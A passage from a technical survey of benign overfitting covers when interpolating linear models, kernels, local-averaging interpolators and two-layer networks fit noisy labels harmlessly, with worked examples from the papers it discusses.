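- If λₖ = 1/kᵃ for k up to p and zero afterward, with a between 0 and 1, the spectrum is benign when p grows faster than n but slower than n to the power 1/(1 − a). For a = 1/2, p must lie well above n and well below n².
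- If the eigenvalues fall exponentially but every one of the p features also carries a little independent noise of variance ν, the spectrum is benign when p grows faster than n and the total added variance pν is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

The second case shows why the tail must not be too light. A direction belongs to the head if nλᵢ exceeds the tail sum. As pν shrinks, more of the exponentially decaying eigenvalues meet this condition, and their number grows like ln(n/(pν)). This number becomes comparable to n only when pν is exponentially small in n.

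Bartlett and colleagues conclude that harmless interpolation typically occurs when eigenvalues decay slowly in a space of large but finite dimension, and that infinite-dimensional cases are exceptions. They suggest that the same might hold for deep networks. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models in a huge feature space, but the features in that approximation are not independent, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

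### When the true function is not linear

The first assumption is that the average label is a linear function of the input. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) shows that without it, a perfect fit can converge to the wrong predictor even when the spectrum is ideal.

The reason lies in the built-in ridge penalty. The calculation above treated every training input's tail part as having the same squared length τ. If the tail parts are perpendicular but have different squared lengths tᵢ, the minimum-norm interpolator minimizes

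‖w‖² + e₁²/t₁ + … + eₙ²/tₙ

An example with a long tail part needs only a small change in the tail weights to absorb its error, so it has less influence on the head weights. With many examples the first term becomes negligible, leaving least squares with weight 1/tᵢ on example i. The best linear predictor weights all examples equally. If the true function is linear, the example weights don't matter, since the true vector minimizes the expected error under any of them. If it is not, the best linear approximation depends on how the inputs are weighted.

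Shamir's example has one strong feature x₁, drawn uniformly from an interval [−a, a], and a noiseless label exp(x₁). The remaining features are Gaussian, scaled so that their total squared length is also close to exp(x₁). The weighted average of the label times x₁ is then the plain average of x₁, which is zero, so the model's weight on x₁ goes to zero. The best linear predictor gives x₁ a positive weight. For a = 1, that weight is about 1.10, and ignoring x₁ gives an excess risk of about 0.41, however many examples and features one adds.

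The example requires both a nonlinear true function and a tail part whose length depends on x₁. The second condition also violates the independence assumption of Bartlett and colleagues. If the tail had the same length at every input, or a length unrelated to x₁ and the label, the weights would cancel and the model would converge to the best linear predictor. Shamir argues that real data rarely follow a linear model exactly, so we should not expect interpolation to be harmless in regression generally. How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly the tail length varies with the important features, and the example deliberately makes that variation extreme.

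Shamir extends the objection to other loss functions. Any exact fit has zero training loss under squared error, absolute error and many other losses, and gradient methods that start from zero reach the same minimum-norm solution for all of them. But the best predictor can depend on the loss. When the noise is skewed, for example, the best predictor is the mean label under squared error and the median label under absolute error. A single interpolator cannot converge to both, so a fit that is harmless under one loss is harmful under the other.

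### Other norms and other distributions

Gradient descent started from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other training methods find other exact fits. In some settings, the widely used optimizer Adam finds the minimum-ℓ∞ solution, the exact fit whose largest absolute weight is smallest. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) studies exact fits that minimize an ℓp norm, the p-th root of the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to the power p. Earlier results for norms other than the Euclidean one mostly required Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir assume only independent sub-Gaussian features and noise, and they prove that the excess risk can go to zero for every p above 1.

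Suppose a linear model is fitted to n training examples and has k signal features, with k much smaller than n, and m tail features that each have variance λ. For the Euclidean norm, benign overfitting requires λm to be much smaller than n and n to be much smaller than m, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. For the ℓ∞ norm, λm² must be much smaller than n. For ℓp norms with p between 1 and 2, more tail features are needed than for the Euclidean norm. At p = 1.5, m must be much larger than n^1.5, which is about 32,000 when n is 1,000.

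In the example with ten strong directions and a million tail directions, λm² is 10 million, so the ℓ∞ condition fails badly. Suppose σ² = 1 and the true weights on the ten strong features are all about 0.7. By Barzilai and Shamir's approximation, the million tail features can fit all the labels, signal included, with no weight larger than about 0.03. The minimum-ℓ∞ fit therefore has no weight above that value, even on the strong features, and loses almost all the signal. The Euclidean fit on the same data keeps 99% of it.

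Their proof replaces the matrix argument with a calculation of how large the tail coefficients must be, in the chosen norm, to fit a given vector of errors. For p above 1, this size is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of the error vector, as in the earlier calculation, because each tail feature combines many small contributions whose sum is approximately Gaussian. The model then keeps the average squared error on the head small.

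For p = 1, the argument fails and the result can fail too. Barzilai and Shamir give an example in which every tail feature is either plus or minus the same number. With enough features, every possible pattern of signs across the training examples appears, and the smallest norm of tail weights that absorbs the errors depends only on the largest error. Fitting then sets the signal weight to reduce that largest error, so a few extreme labels determine the result. They prove that for suitable noise, with probability at least one in five, the excess risk is at least σ² ln(n)/9, which grows without limit as n increases. With Gaussian features of the same variances, the excess risk goes to zero.

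The proof requires more than 2n·2ⁿ features, which is over 10³² for 100 examples. The failure may also occur with far fewer features. In a simulation with 75 points and 2,000 cosine features, the minimum-ℓ1 fit predicted clearly worse than the Euclidean and ℓ∞ fits.

### How much a spectrum may change

In practice nobody knows the spectrum exactly, and a neural network's features change during training. Imanov and colleagues study which changes make a harmless fit harmful. Their theorems concern the sharper approximation used in the table, and mainly D/n. When D/n is small, it is close to the variance divided by σ².

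A small change to the eigenvalues can stop the variance from going to zero. With one eigenvalue of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 1/n², the variance goes to zero as n grows. Suppose n of the small eigenvalues are raised to 1/n. With n = 1,000, this changes a thousand of the million small eigenvalues from 0.000001 to 0.001. The change is negligible by the usual measures of distance between matrices, and it becomes more so as n grows. Yet the variance rises from about 0.002σ² to about 0.17σ² and no longer goes to zero. For each raised eigenvalue λᵢ, nλᵢ is about as large as the tail sum, which puts its direction at the boundary between head and tail. The fit partly estimates each of these n directions, and each adds variance of order σ²/n, so together they add variance of order σ².

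Conversely, huge changes to a covariance matrix can be harmless. Imanov and colleagues prove that changing the matrix in k directions, by any amount, moves D/n by at most 3k/n. In a simulation with 200 examples and 4,000 equally scaled features, replacing k of the eigenvalues with values as large as one million moved D/n by about k/n, because the model has to estimate one more weight for each enlarged direction, however large it becomes.

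In general, an eigenvalue's influence on the variance falls off exponentially with the distance between its logarithm and the logarithm of μ. Directions far above μ already count fully as head, and directions far below it count fully as tail. Imanov and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two spectra by adding up how far the logarithm of each eigenvalue moves, with most of the weight on moves near μ. If this total is small compared with n, a harmless fit stays harmless with respect to variance.

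The rule was tested on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, passed through 3,000 random nonlinear features. With 300 training images, D/n was 0.56 in simulation and 0.53 by the formula. This corresponds to a variance above σ², so the unmodified features are far from the case where fitting label noise is harmless.

| Change to the features' spectrum | D/n by the formula | D/n in simulation |
|---|---|---|
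| none | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 5 largest directions amplified a thousandfold | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 300 directions below μ amplified a thousandfold | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 20 largest directions amplified a thousandfold | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The second and third rows agree with the rule. In the last row, the formula predicts no change because the spectrum near μ is almost the same as before, but the variance rose from about 1.3σ² to about 3.4σ². Imanov and colleagues attribute the rise to dependence between the high-variance and low-variance coordinates of real images, which no formula that uses only the eigenvalues can account for.

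## Kernel regression: three outcomes of fitting noise

Kernel regression falls outside the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues because its features are not independent, but it is still a form of linear regression. The kernel K(x, z) can be written as a sum:

K(x, z) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(z) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(z) + …

The functions φᵢ, called eigenfunctions, are uncorrelated over the input distribution and have an average square of 1. Fitting the data exactly with the kernel is the same as minimum-norm linear regression on the features √λᵢφᵢ(x), of which there are usually infinitely many. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the average square of feature i. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. For the usual kernels, λᵢ falls as the frequency rises, so the fit tends toward smooth curves.

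Some very wide neural networks behave the same way. With enough units and suitably scaled starting weights, each weight moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The features are then the derivatives of the untrained network's output with respect to its weights, and their inner products form the neural tangent kernel. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) notes that training an infinitely wide network of this kind is equivalent to regression with that kernel, with minor modifications. Under other scalings, the features change during training and the equivalence fails.

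### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify learning methods by the limit of their expected test risk as the sample size n grows with the data distribution fixed.

| Outcome | Regression: limit of test risk | Classification with C equally common classes: limit of error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the Bayes risk | the Bayes risk |
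| Tempered | above the Bayes risk but finite | above the Bayes risk but below 1 − 1/C |
| Catastrophic | infinite | 1 − 1/C, the error rate of random guessing |

The nearest-neighbor rule is tempered. With enough data, the nearest training input is almost identical to the new one, so the prediction is the right value plus one training label's noise, and the excess risk approaches σ².

The fixed distribution matters because a practitioner who collects more data usually measures the same quantities on more cases, whereas many proofs of benign overfitting let the number of input dimensions grow with n.

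Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) define catastrophic overfitting differently in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*. They call overfitting catastrophic if, for some true function, the error stays above a positive constant no matter how little label noise there is. Under the original definition, a function that returns the training labels at the training inputs and zero everywhere else can count as tempered because its squared error is finite, even though it has learned nothing.

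### A formula for the risk

Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximation that several groups had derived with methods from statistical physics. It extends the sharper variance approximation used for linear models above. Let vᵢ be the coefficient of the true function on φᵢ, and let Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ), where μ solves

L₁ + L₂ + … + δ/μ = n

With D again denoting the sum of the Lᵢ², the expected test risk is approximately

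[n/(n − D)] · [σ² + Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²]

Lᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of component i the fit learns. Without a ridge penalty, the Lᵢ sum to n. As n grows, μ goes to zero and every Lᵢ approaches 1, so the error in learning the true function disappears under mild conditions. The limiting risk is then σ² times the limit of n/(n − D).

Since the shares add up to n, n − D equals the sum of Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ). Only components that are partly learned contribute much to this sum. If the fit learns a little of each of a great many components, n − D is close to n and the noise adds little to the risk. If it learns about n components fully and the rest hardly at all, n − D is small and the risk is large.

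For eigenvalues λᵢ = i^(−a) with a above 1, Lᵢ = 1/(1 + μiᵃ), and integrals can replace the sums when n is large. Let I₁ and I₂ be the integrals of 1/(1 + xᵃ) and 1/(1 + xᵃ)² from zero to infinity. Integrating I₁ by parts gives I₁ = a(I₁ − I₂), so I₂ = (1 − 1/a)I₁. Therefore D/n approaches I₂/I₁ = 1 − 1/a, and n/(n − D) approaches a.

Mallinar and colleagues prove the following limits for the formula without a ridge penalty:

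| Eigenvalues | Limit of D/n | Limiting test risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i(ln i)ᶜ), with c above 1 | 0 | σ² | benign |
| i^(−a), with a above 1 | 1 − 1/a | aσ² | tempered |
| i^(−ln i), or any faster decay | 1 | infinite | catastrophic |

The benign row matches the condition that Bartlett and colleagues found for infinite spectra. For the power laws that fail this condition, the formula also gives how much harm the noise does. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel in a fixed dimension whose eigenvalues decay slowly enough to be benign. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes any of these spectra benign, but the model then doesn't fit its labels exactly.

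### The Laplace and Gaussian kernels

For inputs in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/s), decay like i^(−(d+1)/d). The exponent a is therefore 1 + 1/d, and the formula gives a limiting excess risk of σ²/d, which is σ² in one dimension and 0.1σ² in ten. When the inputs lie on a sphere, the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks with ReLU units, which map t to max(0, t), decay at the same rate, so these kernels are tempered too by the same formula.

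Mallinar and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel decay like exp(−i^(2/d)), faster than any power law. In two dimensions that is exp(−i). The shares Lᵢ then drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a few steps of i = n, and n − D stays close to 1. The risk is therefore about nσ², which grows without limit as n increases.

The risk grows much more slowly in higher dimensions. Under the same decay, it is roughly (2/d)n^(2/d)σ² for large n. With 100,000 examples, the formula gives a risk of about 100,000σ² in two dimensions and about 2σ² in ten. This helps explain why fitting wrong labels raised the Gaussian kernel's test error so little on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. In tests on a sphere in about 1,000 dimensions, Mallinar and colleagues saw no blow-up in risk with as many as a million examples. Classifying methods by their risk in the limit of infinite data can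 therefore be a poor guide to how they perform at the sample sizes people use.

They also fitted pure noise on low-dimensional spheres, where the best prediction is zero everywhere. As the number of training samples grew, the Laplace kernel's error leveled off, the Gaussian kernel's error diverged, and the error of a Gaussian kernel with a ridge penalty of 0.1 approached the best possible value.

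### Checking the formula in one dimension

In one dimension, the Laplace interpolator between two neighboring training inputs is a combination of exp(x/s) and exp(−x/s), which is almost a straight line when the gap between them is much smaller than s. With more data the gaps shrink, and the fit approaches straight lines joining the training points.

Consider a new input that lies a fraction u of the way from one training input to the next. If the two labels have noise ε₁ and ε₂, the noise in the prediction is (1 − u)ε₁ + uε₂, which has variance σ²[(1 − u)² + u²]. Within a small gap, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The integrals of (1 − u)² and u² over that range are both 1/3, so the excess risk approaches 2σ²/3, whereas the formula gives σ².

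The formula therefore puts the kernel in the right class but overstates the excess risk by half. It uses the kernel's eigenvalues, but the error arises because it treats the values φᵢ(x) as independent Gaussian numbers. On a circle, they are sines and cosines of a single angle, so the first two determine all the others. When Mallinar and colleagues simulated 10,000 independent Gaussian features with power-law eigenvalues, the test risk was close to aσ². For the Laplace kernel on spheres, they found that the excess risk fell in proportion to 1/d, but could not tell whether the constant was 1 or smaller. The one-dimensional calculation shows that it can be smaller.

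Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues also question the Gaussian assumption. Their paper, *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024), reports a qualitative difference in overfitting that did not appear in earlier analyses based on Gaussian features. It still finds that, without a ridge penalty, the Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically and the Laplace kernel does not.

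The straight-line calculation extends to d dimensions if we divide the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training points at the corners and interpolate linearly inside each. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra analyzed this method in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*. Each prediction is a weighted average of d + 1 labels, and for a random point in a simplex the squared weights add up to 2/(d + 2) on average. The excess risk is therefore 2σ²/3 in one dimension and σ²/6 in ten. It is lower in high dimensions because each prediction averages more labels, so the noise in each label has less effect.

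### Why more data does not help in a fixed dimension

In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved that the Laplace interpolator keeps a positive excess risk in any fixed odd dimension. Their proof does not use the Gaussian approximation, and the result holds for every kernel width, including one chosen after seeing the data. They assumed an odd dimension for technical simplicity.

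Their argument compares the kernel's width with the typical distance between neighboring training inputs, which is about n^(−1/d).

- A wide kernel produces a smooth fit. At each training input the fit is wrong by the full label noise, and because it cannot change quickly, it stays wrong in a surrounding ball with a radius of about n^(−1/d). Such a ball has a volume of about 1/n. There are about n of them, so together they cover a fixed share of the space at every sample size.
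- A narrow kernel lets the fit return to zero between training inputs, which confines the noise. But the fit then misses the true function as well, and its error is at least a fixed fraction of the true function's average square.

The two cases overlap, so they cover every intermediate width. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit extended the conclusion to a broad class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022).

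Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024) showed in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* that the Gaussian kernel interpolator is never consistent in a fixed dimension, even when the kernel's width is tuned to the sample size. With enough label noise, it is always worse than predicting zero everywhere. A very narrow kernel avoids infinite risk only by predicting almost zero away from the training inputs. Whether this counts as tempered or catastrophic depends on which of the two definitions one uses.

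Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that the problem is not specific to kernels. A Sobolev space contains functions whose derivatives up to some order k are not too large, and its norm adds up the sizes of those derivatives, each measured by integrating its q-th power. In odd dimensions d, the Laplace kernel's norm is of this type, with q = 2 and k = (d + 1)/2. Earlier proofs needed q = 2, where the smoothest interpolator can be found by solving a linear system. The new proof allows any q from 1 upward, noise whose variance changes with the input, and most regression losses.

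They also drop the requirement that the fit be the smoothest possible. If an interpolator's norm is at most c times the minimum, then with high probability its excess risk for large n is at least a constant times

c^(−qd/(kq − d))

The constant does not depend on n. In three dimensions with q = 2 and k = 2, which corresponds to the Laplace kernel, the exponent is −6, so the lower bound on excess risk is 64 times smaller for a function with twice the minimum norm. Because the bound weakens quickly for rougher interpolators, it does not rule out very rough ones that predict well.

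The proof uses the same idea as the wide-kernel case above. Placing a separate bump on each training point gives an exact fit, so the minimum-norm fit can have no larger norm than this one. A function with a norm that small cannot drop away quickly enough from most of the noisy labels, so it stays wrong in balls around them that together cover a fixed share of the space. The theorem requires k to lie between d/q and 1.5d/q, so it does not cover very smooth functions. For squared error on a sphere, Haas and colleagues cover kernels of every finite degree of Sobolev smoothness, but only for the risk averaged over training sets.

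These theorems rule out benign overfitting but do not give the size of the remaining risk. Haas and colleagues also show that overfitting can be harmful without an exact fit. For a range of kernels, the excess risk stays positive whenever the training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and the norm is comparable to the minimum. This result covers kernel models trained by gradient descent and stopped late, and models with a ridge penalty too small to prevent overfitting.

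### High dimension as a built-in penalty

The outcome changes if the input dimension d grows with the sample size n. *Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) studied kernels of the form K(x, z) = h(xᵀz/d), where h is a smooth, curved function and d is of the same order as n.

In high dimensions, two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so xᵀz/d is close to zero and h is close to its tangent line there, h(0) + h′(0)xᵀz/d. For an input compared with itself, xᵀx/d is close to the average variance per coordinate, t, which is not small. The diagonal entries of the kernel matrix therefore exceed the tangent line by about

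h(t) − h(0) − h′(0)t

With h(t) = exp(2t) and t = 0.5, a diagonal entry is about 2.72, while the tangent line at 0 gives 2. The extra 0.72 on every diagonal entry has the same effect as a ridge penalty of 0.72. The kernel interpolator therefore behaves approximately like ridge regression on the original inputs, even though it fits every label. A linear h has no curvature, so it provides no such penalty.

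Liang and Rakhlin bound the variance and the squared bias of the interpolator. They evaluated the bounds, up to constant factors, for 100 input dimensions and 500 examples, with the inputs' variance spread more or less evenly across directions:

| Spread of the input variance | Built-in penalty | Variance bound | Bias bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| concentrated in few directions | 0.005 | 14.3 | 0.08 |
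| intermediate | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| nearly even | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.62 |

A larger built-in penalty reduces the variance and increases the bias, as an explicit penalty would, but the data and the kernel set its size. The bounds on variance and bias can both be small. If the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and ν in all others, the variance bound is about d/(nν) and the bias bound is about ν. Choosing ν = √(d/n) makes both about √(d/n), which is 0.1 when there are 100 examples per dimension. The theorem assumes that a linear transformation can make the input coordinates independent, which Liang and Rakhlin call a strong assumption and which image pixels do not satisfy. Even so, they found that test error was lowest with no ridge penalty for nearly all pairs of MNIST digits.

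Medvedev and colleagues give an example in which the Gaussian kernel overfits benignly even though the dimension grows more slowly than any power of n. But growth in proportion to ln n is too slow for benign overfitting with a class of kernels on the sphere that includes the Gaussian.

### Adding narrow spikes to a smooth kernel

Haas and colleagues argue that what decides the outcome is how sharply the fitted function can change, and that high dimension is only one way to allow sharp changes. They constructed a kernel that overfits benignly in any fixed dimension by adding a narrow spike to an ordinary smooth kernel:

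K(x, z) = K_smooth(x, z) + ρK_spike(x, z)

The spike kernel equals 1 when x = z and falls to almost zero within a tiny distance. If the spikes are narrower than the gaps between training inputs, the spike kernel's matrix is nearly the identity, so the full kernel matrix is nearly the smooth kernel's matrix with ρ added to the diagonal. The weights are then nearly those of ridge regression with the smooth kernel and penalty ρ. At a new input the spikes contribute almost nothing, so the prediction is also nearly that of ridge regression. At a training input the spike adds exactly the difference between the ridge prediction and the noisy label. The spikes play the same role as the long tail of weak features in linear regression.

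Haas and colleagues prove that the interpolator is consistent if ρ shrinks slowly enough and the spikes narrow quickly enough. The widest allowed spike shrinks slightly faster than n^(−2/d), which is about the distance between the closest pair among n random points. For 1,000 examples, n^(−2/d) is one millionth in one dimension and about 0.25 in ten, so the spikes must be extremely sharp in low dimensions but only moderately sharp in high dimensions. With suitable choices, the excess risk falls at the best possible rate for the true function's smoothness, up to a logarithmic factor. This does not contradict the Sobolev theorem, because the norm of a spiky interpolator outgrows any fixed multiple of the minimum norm.

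The same idea carries over to wide networks through the neural tangent kernel. Haas and colleagues added a small, rapid oscillation, approximately 0.014 sin(100x + π/4), to the ReLU function and trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the noise and predicted poorly, while the modified one fitted all 15 labels and came close to the lowest possible test error. Replacing the modified function with plain ReLU after training, with the weights unchanged, removed the spikes and left a smooth estimate of the true function. Other amplitudes and frequencies worked less well, and they leave open how to design such functions for larger networks and datasets.

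### Interpolation by local averaging

A much older method can produce all three outcomes, depending on a single setting. The Nadaraya-Watson interpolator that Barzilai and colleagues study classifies a new input x by a weighted vote of the training labels, each +1 or −1, where example i has weight 1/‖x − xᵢ‖ᵇ. The weight of example i grows without bound as x approaches xᵢ, so the method reproduces every training label for any positive b.

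In d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest training input is roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so the input's weight is roughly proportional to i^(−b/d). The table shows how this divides the total weight among a million training examples if the distances are exactly proportional to i^(1/d).

| Exponent b | Weight of i-th neighbor | Nearest neighbor's share | Share of the nearest 1% | Outcome |
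|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 1/√i | 0.05% | 10% | catastrophic |
| d | 1/i | 7% | 68% | benign |
| 2d | 1/i² | 61% | almost 100% | tempered |

When b is below d, distant examples dominate the vote, so the prediction follows the overall majority. For some true functions, it is wrong on a fixed share of the inputs even with very little label noise. When b is above d, a limited number of neighbors decide the vote however large n is, so a wrong label distorts nearby predictions. If a fraction f of the labels is wrong, Barzilai and colleagues prove that the limiting error against the true labels is at most about f, up to logarithmic factors, and at least a constant times a power of f, which is f⁴ when b = 2d.

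At b = d, the nearest neighbor's share of the vote goes to zero as n grows, which averages out the noise. Meanwhile, the share held by any fixed fraction of the data closest to the query point approaches 100%, which keeps the vote local. Both happen only at the rate of 1/ln n, so convergence may be slow. Luc Devroye and colleagues proved consistency for b = d in 1998. A practitioner would have to set b exactly equal to the input dimension. An exponent slightly too large adds some error from wrong labels, while one slightly too small can eventually make the method fail even on nearly clean data.

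## Proofs for classifiers and trained two-layer networks

Squared error increases with any deviation from the true value, while a classifier's error rate depends only on whether its output has the right sign. A model that fits noisy labels can therefore shrink the signal almost to zero and still classify well, if the error from fitting the noise is even smaller.

### Survival and contamination

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, compared the two tasks in one linear model with Gaussian features. The true value to predict in regression is a single feature scaled to variance 1. The classification label is the sign of that value, flipped with probability f. In both tasks the model is the minimum-norm interpolator, fitted either to the true values or to the labels +1 and −1.

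On a new input, the interpolator's output is A times the true value plus B times an independent standard normal number. Muthukumar and colleagues call A the survival of the signal and B the contamination from the other features. The errors are then

excess squared error = (1 − A)² + B²

excess classification error = 1/2 − arctan(A/B)/π

where the classification error counts mistakes against the unflipped labels. Regression needs A near 1 and B near 0, while classification needs only a large ratio A/B. With A = 0.1 and B = 0.01, the excess squared error is 0.81, not much better than the 1 of always predicting zero, but the classifier is wrong on only 3.2% of new inputs.

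The built-in ridge penalty of linear regression explains when this happens. Suppose the true value is one of a few strong features with variance V, and there are also d weak features with variance 1. The weak features act as a ridge penalty of about d, so A is about nV/(nV + d), or roughly nV/d when the shrinkage is severe. They also fit a label vector of squared length n, which makes B about √(n/d). The ratio A/B is then about V√(n/d). Regression needs V to be much larger than d/n, but classification only needs V to be much larger than √(d/n).

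Muthukumar and colleagues prove that these are the right thresholds in the limit where d, V and the number of strong features are powers of n. For 10,000 examples and a million weak features, the thresholds are 100 and 10:

| Variance of a strong feature (weak features have 1) | Limit of excess squared error | Limit of excess classification error |
|---|---|---|
| well above 100 | 0 | 0 |
| between 10 and 100 | 1, as for always predicting zero | 0 |
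| well below 10 | 1 | 1/2, as for random guessing |

Flipping labels does not change these thresholds. Flipping a share f of them multiplies A by 1 − 2f, and replacing the true values by their signs multiplies it by √(2/π), about 0.8. Both factors are positive constants, so A/B still grows without limit. In the middle row, B also goes to zero, so regression fails there because the fit shrinks the signal.

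### Combining two sets of inputs

Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, study a linear model that receives two blocks of features together, such as readings from two sensors. Both blocks are Gaussian, and the second is a linear function of the first plus an independent part. The regression task is to predict a hidden score, and the classification task is to predict the sign of that same score. The model is again the minimum-norm interpolator, trained on either block alone or on both.

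For regression, Liu and Xia give a condition on the effective ranks of the covariance matrix under which a perfect fit is harmless. If each block of the input meets the condition, the combined input does too, however strongly the blocks are correlated. Without the condition, two blocks that each lead to vanishing excess risk can, when combined, produce excess risk that does not vanish. Even adding a component whose total variance goes to zero can change the outcome if that variance is spread over the wrong part of the spectrum, much as slightly raising a thousand tiny eigenvalues did in the example from Imanov and colleagues.

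For classification there is no such guarantee, because combining blocks changes survival and contamination separately. In the approximation above, when the shrinkage is severe, doubling the number of weak features divides the contamination by √2 but halves the survival, so the classifier gets worse. Liu and Xia show that two harmless blocks can become harmful when combined, and that two harmful blocks can become harmless. Classification and regression can also respond differently to the same inputs. In one construction, each block fails at both tasks, and combining them makes only classification succeed. In another, each block succeeds at both tasks, and combining them makes only regression fail.

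### Maximum-margin classifiers with flipped labels

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·output)). When a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector w with yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest vector for which each of these products equals 1. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the two vectors are the same when there are enough features. For equally scaled Gaussian features, more than 10n ln n + n − 1 features suffice with high probability, which is about 70,000 for 1,000 examples. Shamir's example of failed regression needed a nonlinear true function, but Shamir finds that fitting a linear model to a nonlinear function does far less harm in maximum-margin classification.

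Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, bounded the test error of the maximum-margin classifier when some labels are wrong. In their data model, the clean label ỹ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = ỹu + z. Here u is a fixed vector of length ‖u‖, and z is noise with d independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. An adversary may then flip labels, as long as the share f stays below a small constant. The squared length ‖u‖² must be at least a constant times ln n, and d must be at least a constant times both n‖u‖² and n² ln n. With high probability, the classifier then fits every training label, and its test error is at most

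f + exp(−c‖u‖⁴/d)

for some constant c. The Bayes risk is f if the flips are random.

A much simpler classifier shows where such conditions come from. Let w be the sum of all the yᵢxᵢ, which is the direction of the first gradient step from zero, and let z be standard normal. For training example k, the product yₖwᵀxₖ has three parts:

- the example's own squared length, about d
- the shared signal, about (1 − 2f)n‖u‖², with a minus sign if the label is flipped
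- random overlaps with the noise in the other examples, about √(nd) in size

The classifier fits a flipped label if the example's own part outweighs the other two, which requires d to be larger than n‖u‖² and n. A new input has no such part, but the signal is still (1 − 2f)n‖u‖² and the noise is still about √(nd), so the test error is close to f when n‖u‖⁴ is much larger than d.

With n = 1,000, d = 10 million, ‖u‖² = 1,000 and f = 0.1, a flipped training example contributes 10,000,000 toward its own wrong label and the signal contributes 800,000 against it, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label. On a new input, the signal contributes 800,000 toward the correct label, and the random noise has a standard deviation of about 100,000. The classifier has memorized a hundred wrong labels, but it misclassifies a new input only if the noise exceeds about eight standard deviations in the wrong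 direction.

Training to zero loss is harder to analyze than this sum because examples with larger losses change the weights more, so the mislabeled ones could dominate. Chatterji and Long rule this out by proving that the losses of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other. They also simulated 100 training examples with 5% of the labels flipped. One hundred features agreed with the clean label 70% of the time, and up to 2,900 more were random. Training error was zero in every run. As the number of random features grew, test error fell and then rose, because the added features at first helped fit the wrong labels but eventually obscured the signal.

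### Networks whose hidden weights move

*Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and Gretton, 2021) gives an early result for random-feature regression with ReLU units, where the hidden layer is not trained. The theory predicts that excess risk starts to rise again once the number of parameters exceeds the order of n².

In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) study a network with one hidden layer of any width and a smoothed leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs. They fix the output weights at random signs and train the hidden weights by gradient descent on the logistic loss, from a small random start. They use Chatterji and Long's data model and also require the noise z to have a strongly log-concave density, as a Gaussian does.

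The share of flipped labels can be any value up to a small constant, which the theorem doesn't specify. The dimension d must again be at least a constant times n‖u‖² and n² ln n. With high probability, the network then classifies every training example correctly, wrong labels included, its training loss falls as low as one likes, and its test error is at most

f + 2exp(−n‖u‖⁴/(Cd))

for a constant C. The exponent contains the factor n that the simple sum suggested and that the linear bound lacked. For random flips, no method can do better except by a constant factor in the exponent. The theorem does not rely on the neural tangent kernel approximation: a single training step already moves the hidden weights by at least a constant times ‖u‖, measured relative to their starting size.

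The proof relies on the high dimension, which makes the inner product of two training inputs far smaller than their squared lengths. The network's gradients at the two inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so a step that reduces one example's loss barely affects the others. Examples with a large loss improve faster, which keeps all the losses within a constant factor of each other. The clean examples push the weights along u and the flipped ones push against it. Because the losses are comparable and most examples are clean, the weights move along u overall.

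### How the network learns the signal and memorizes noise

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tracks the weights through training. Each input consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, holds yu, where y is the example's label and u is a signal shared by all examples. The other holds Gaussian noise ξᵢ, drawn separately for each example with variance ν² per coordinate. Each filter (a hidden unit's weight vector) is applied to both patches. Half the filters contribute to the score for one class and half to the score for the other. The activation function is max(0, t)^q with q above 2.

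Because gradient steps only ever add multiples of u and of the training noise vectors, each filter equals its starting value plus

±g·u/‖u‖² + r₁ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + rₙξₙ/‖ξₙ‖²

The coefficient g measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and rᵢ measures how far it has memorized the noise of example i. Training proceeds as follows:

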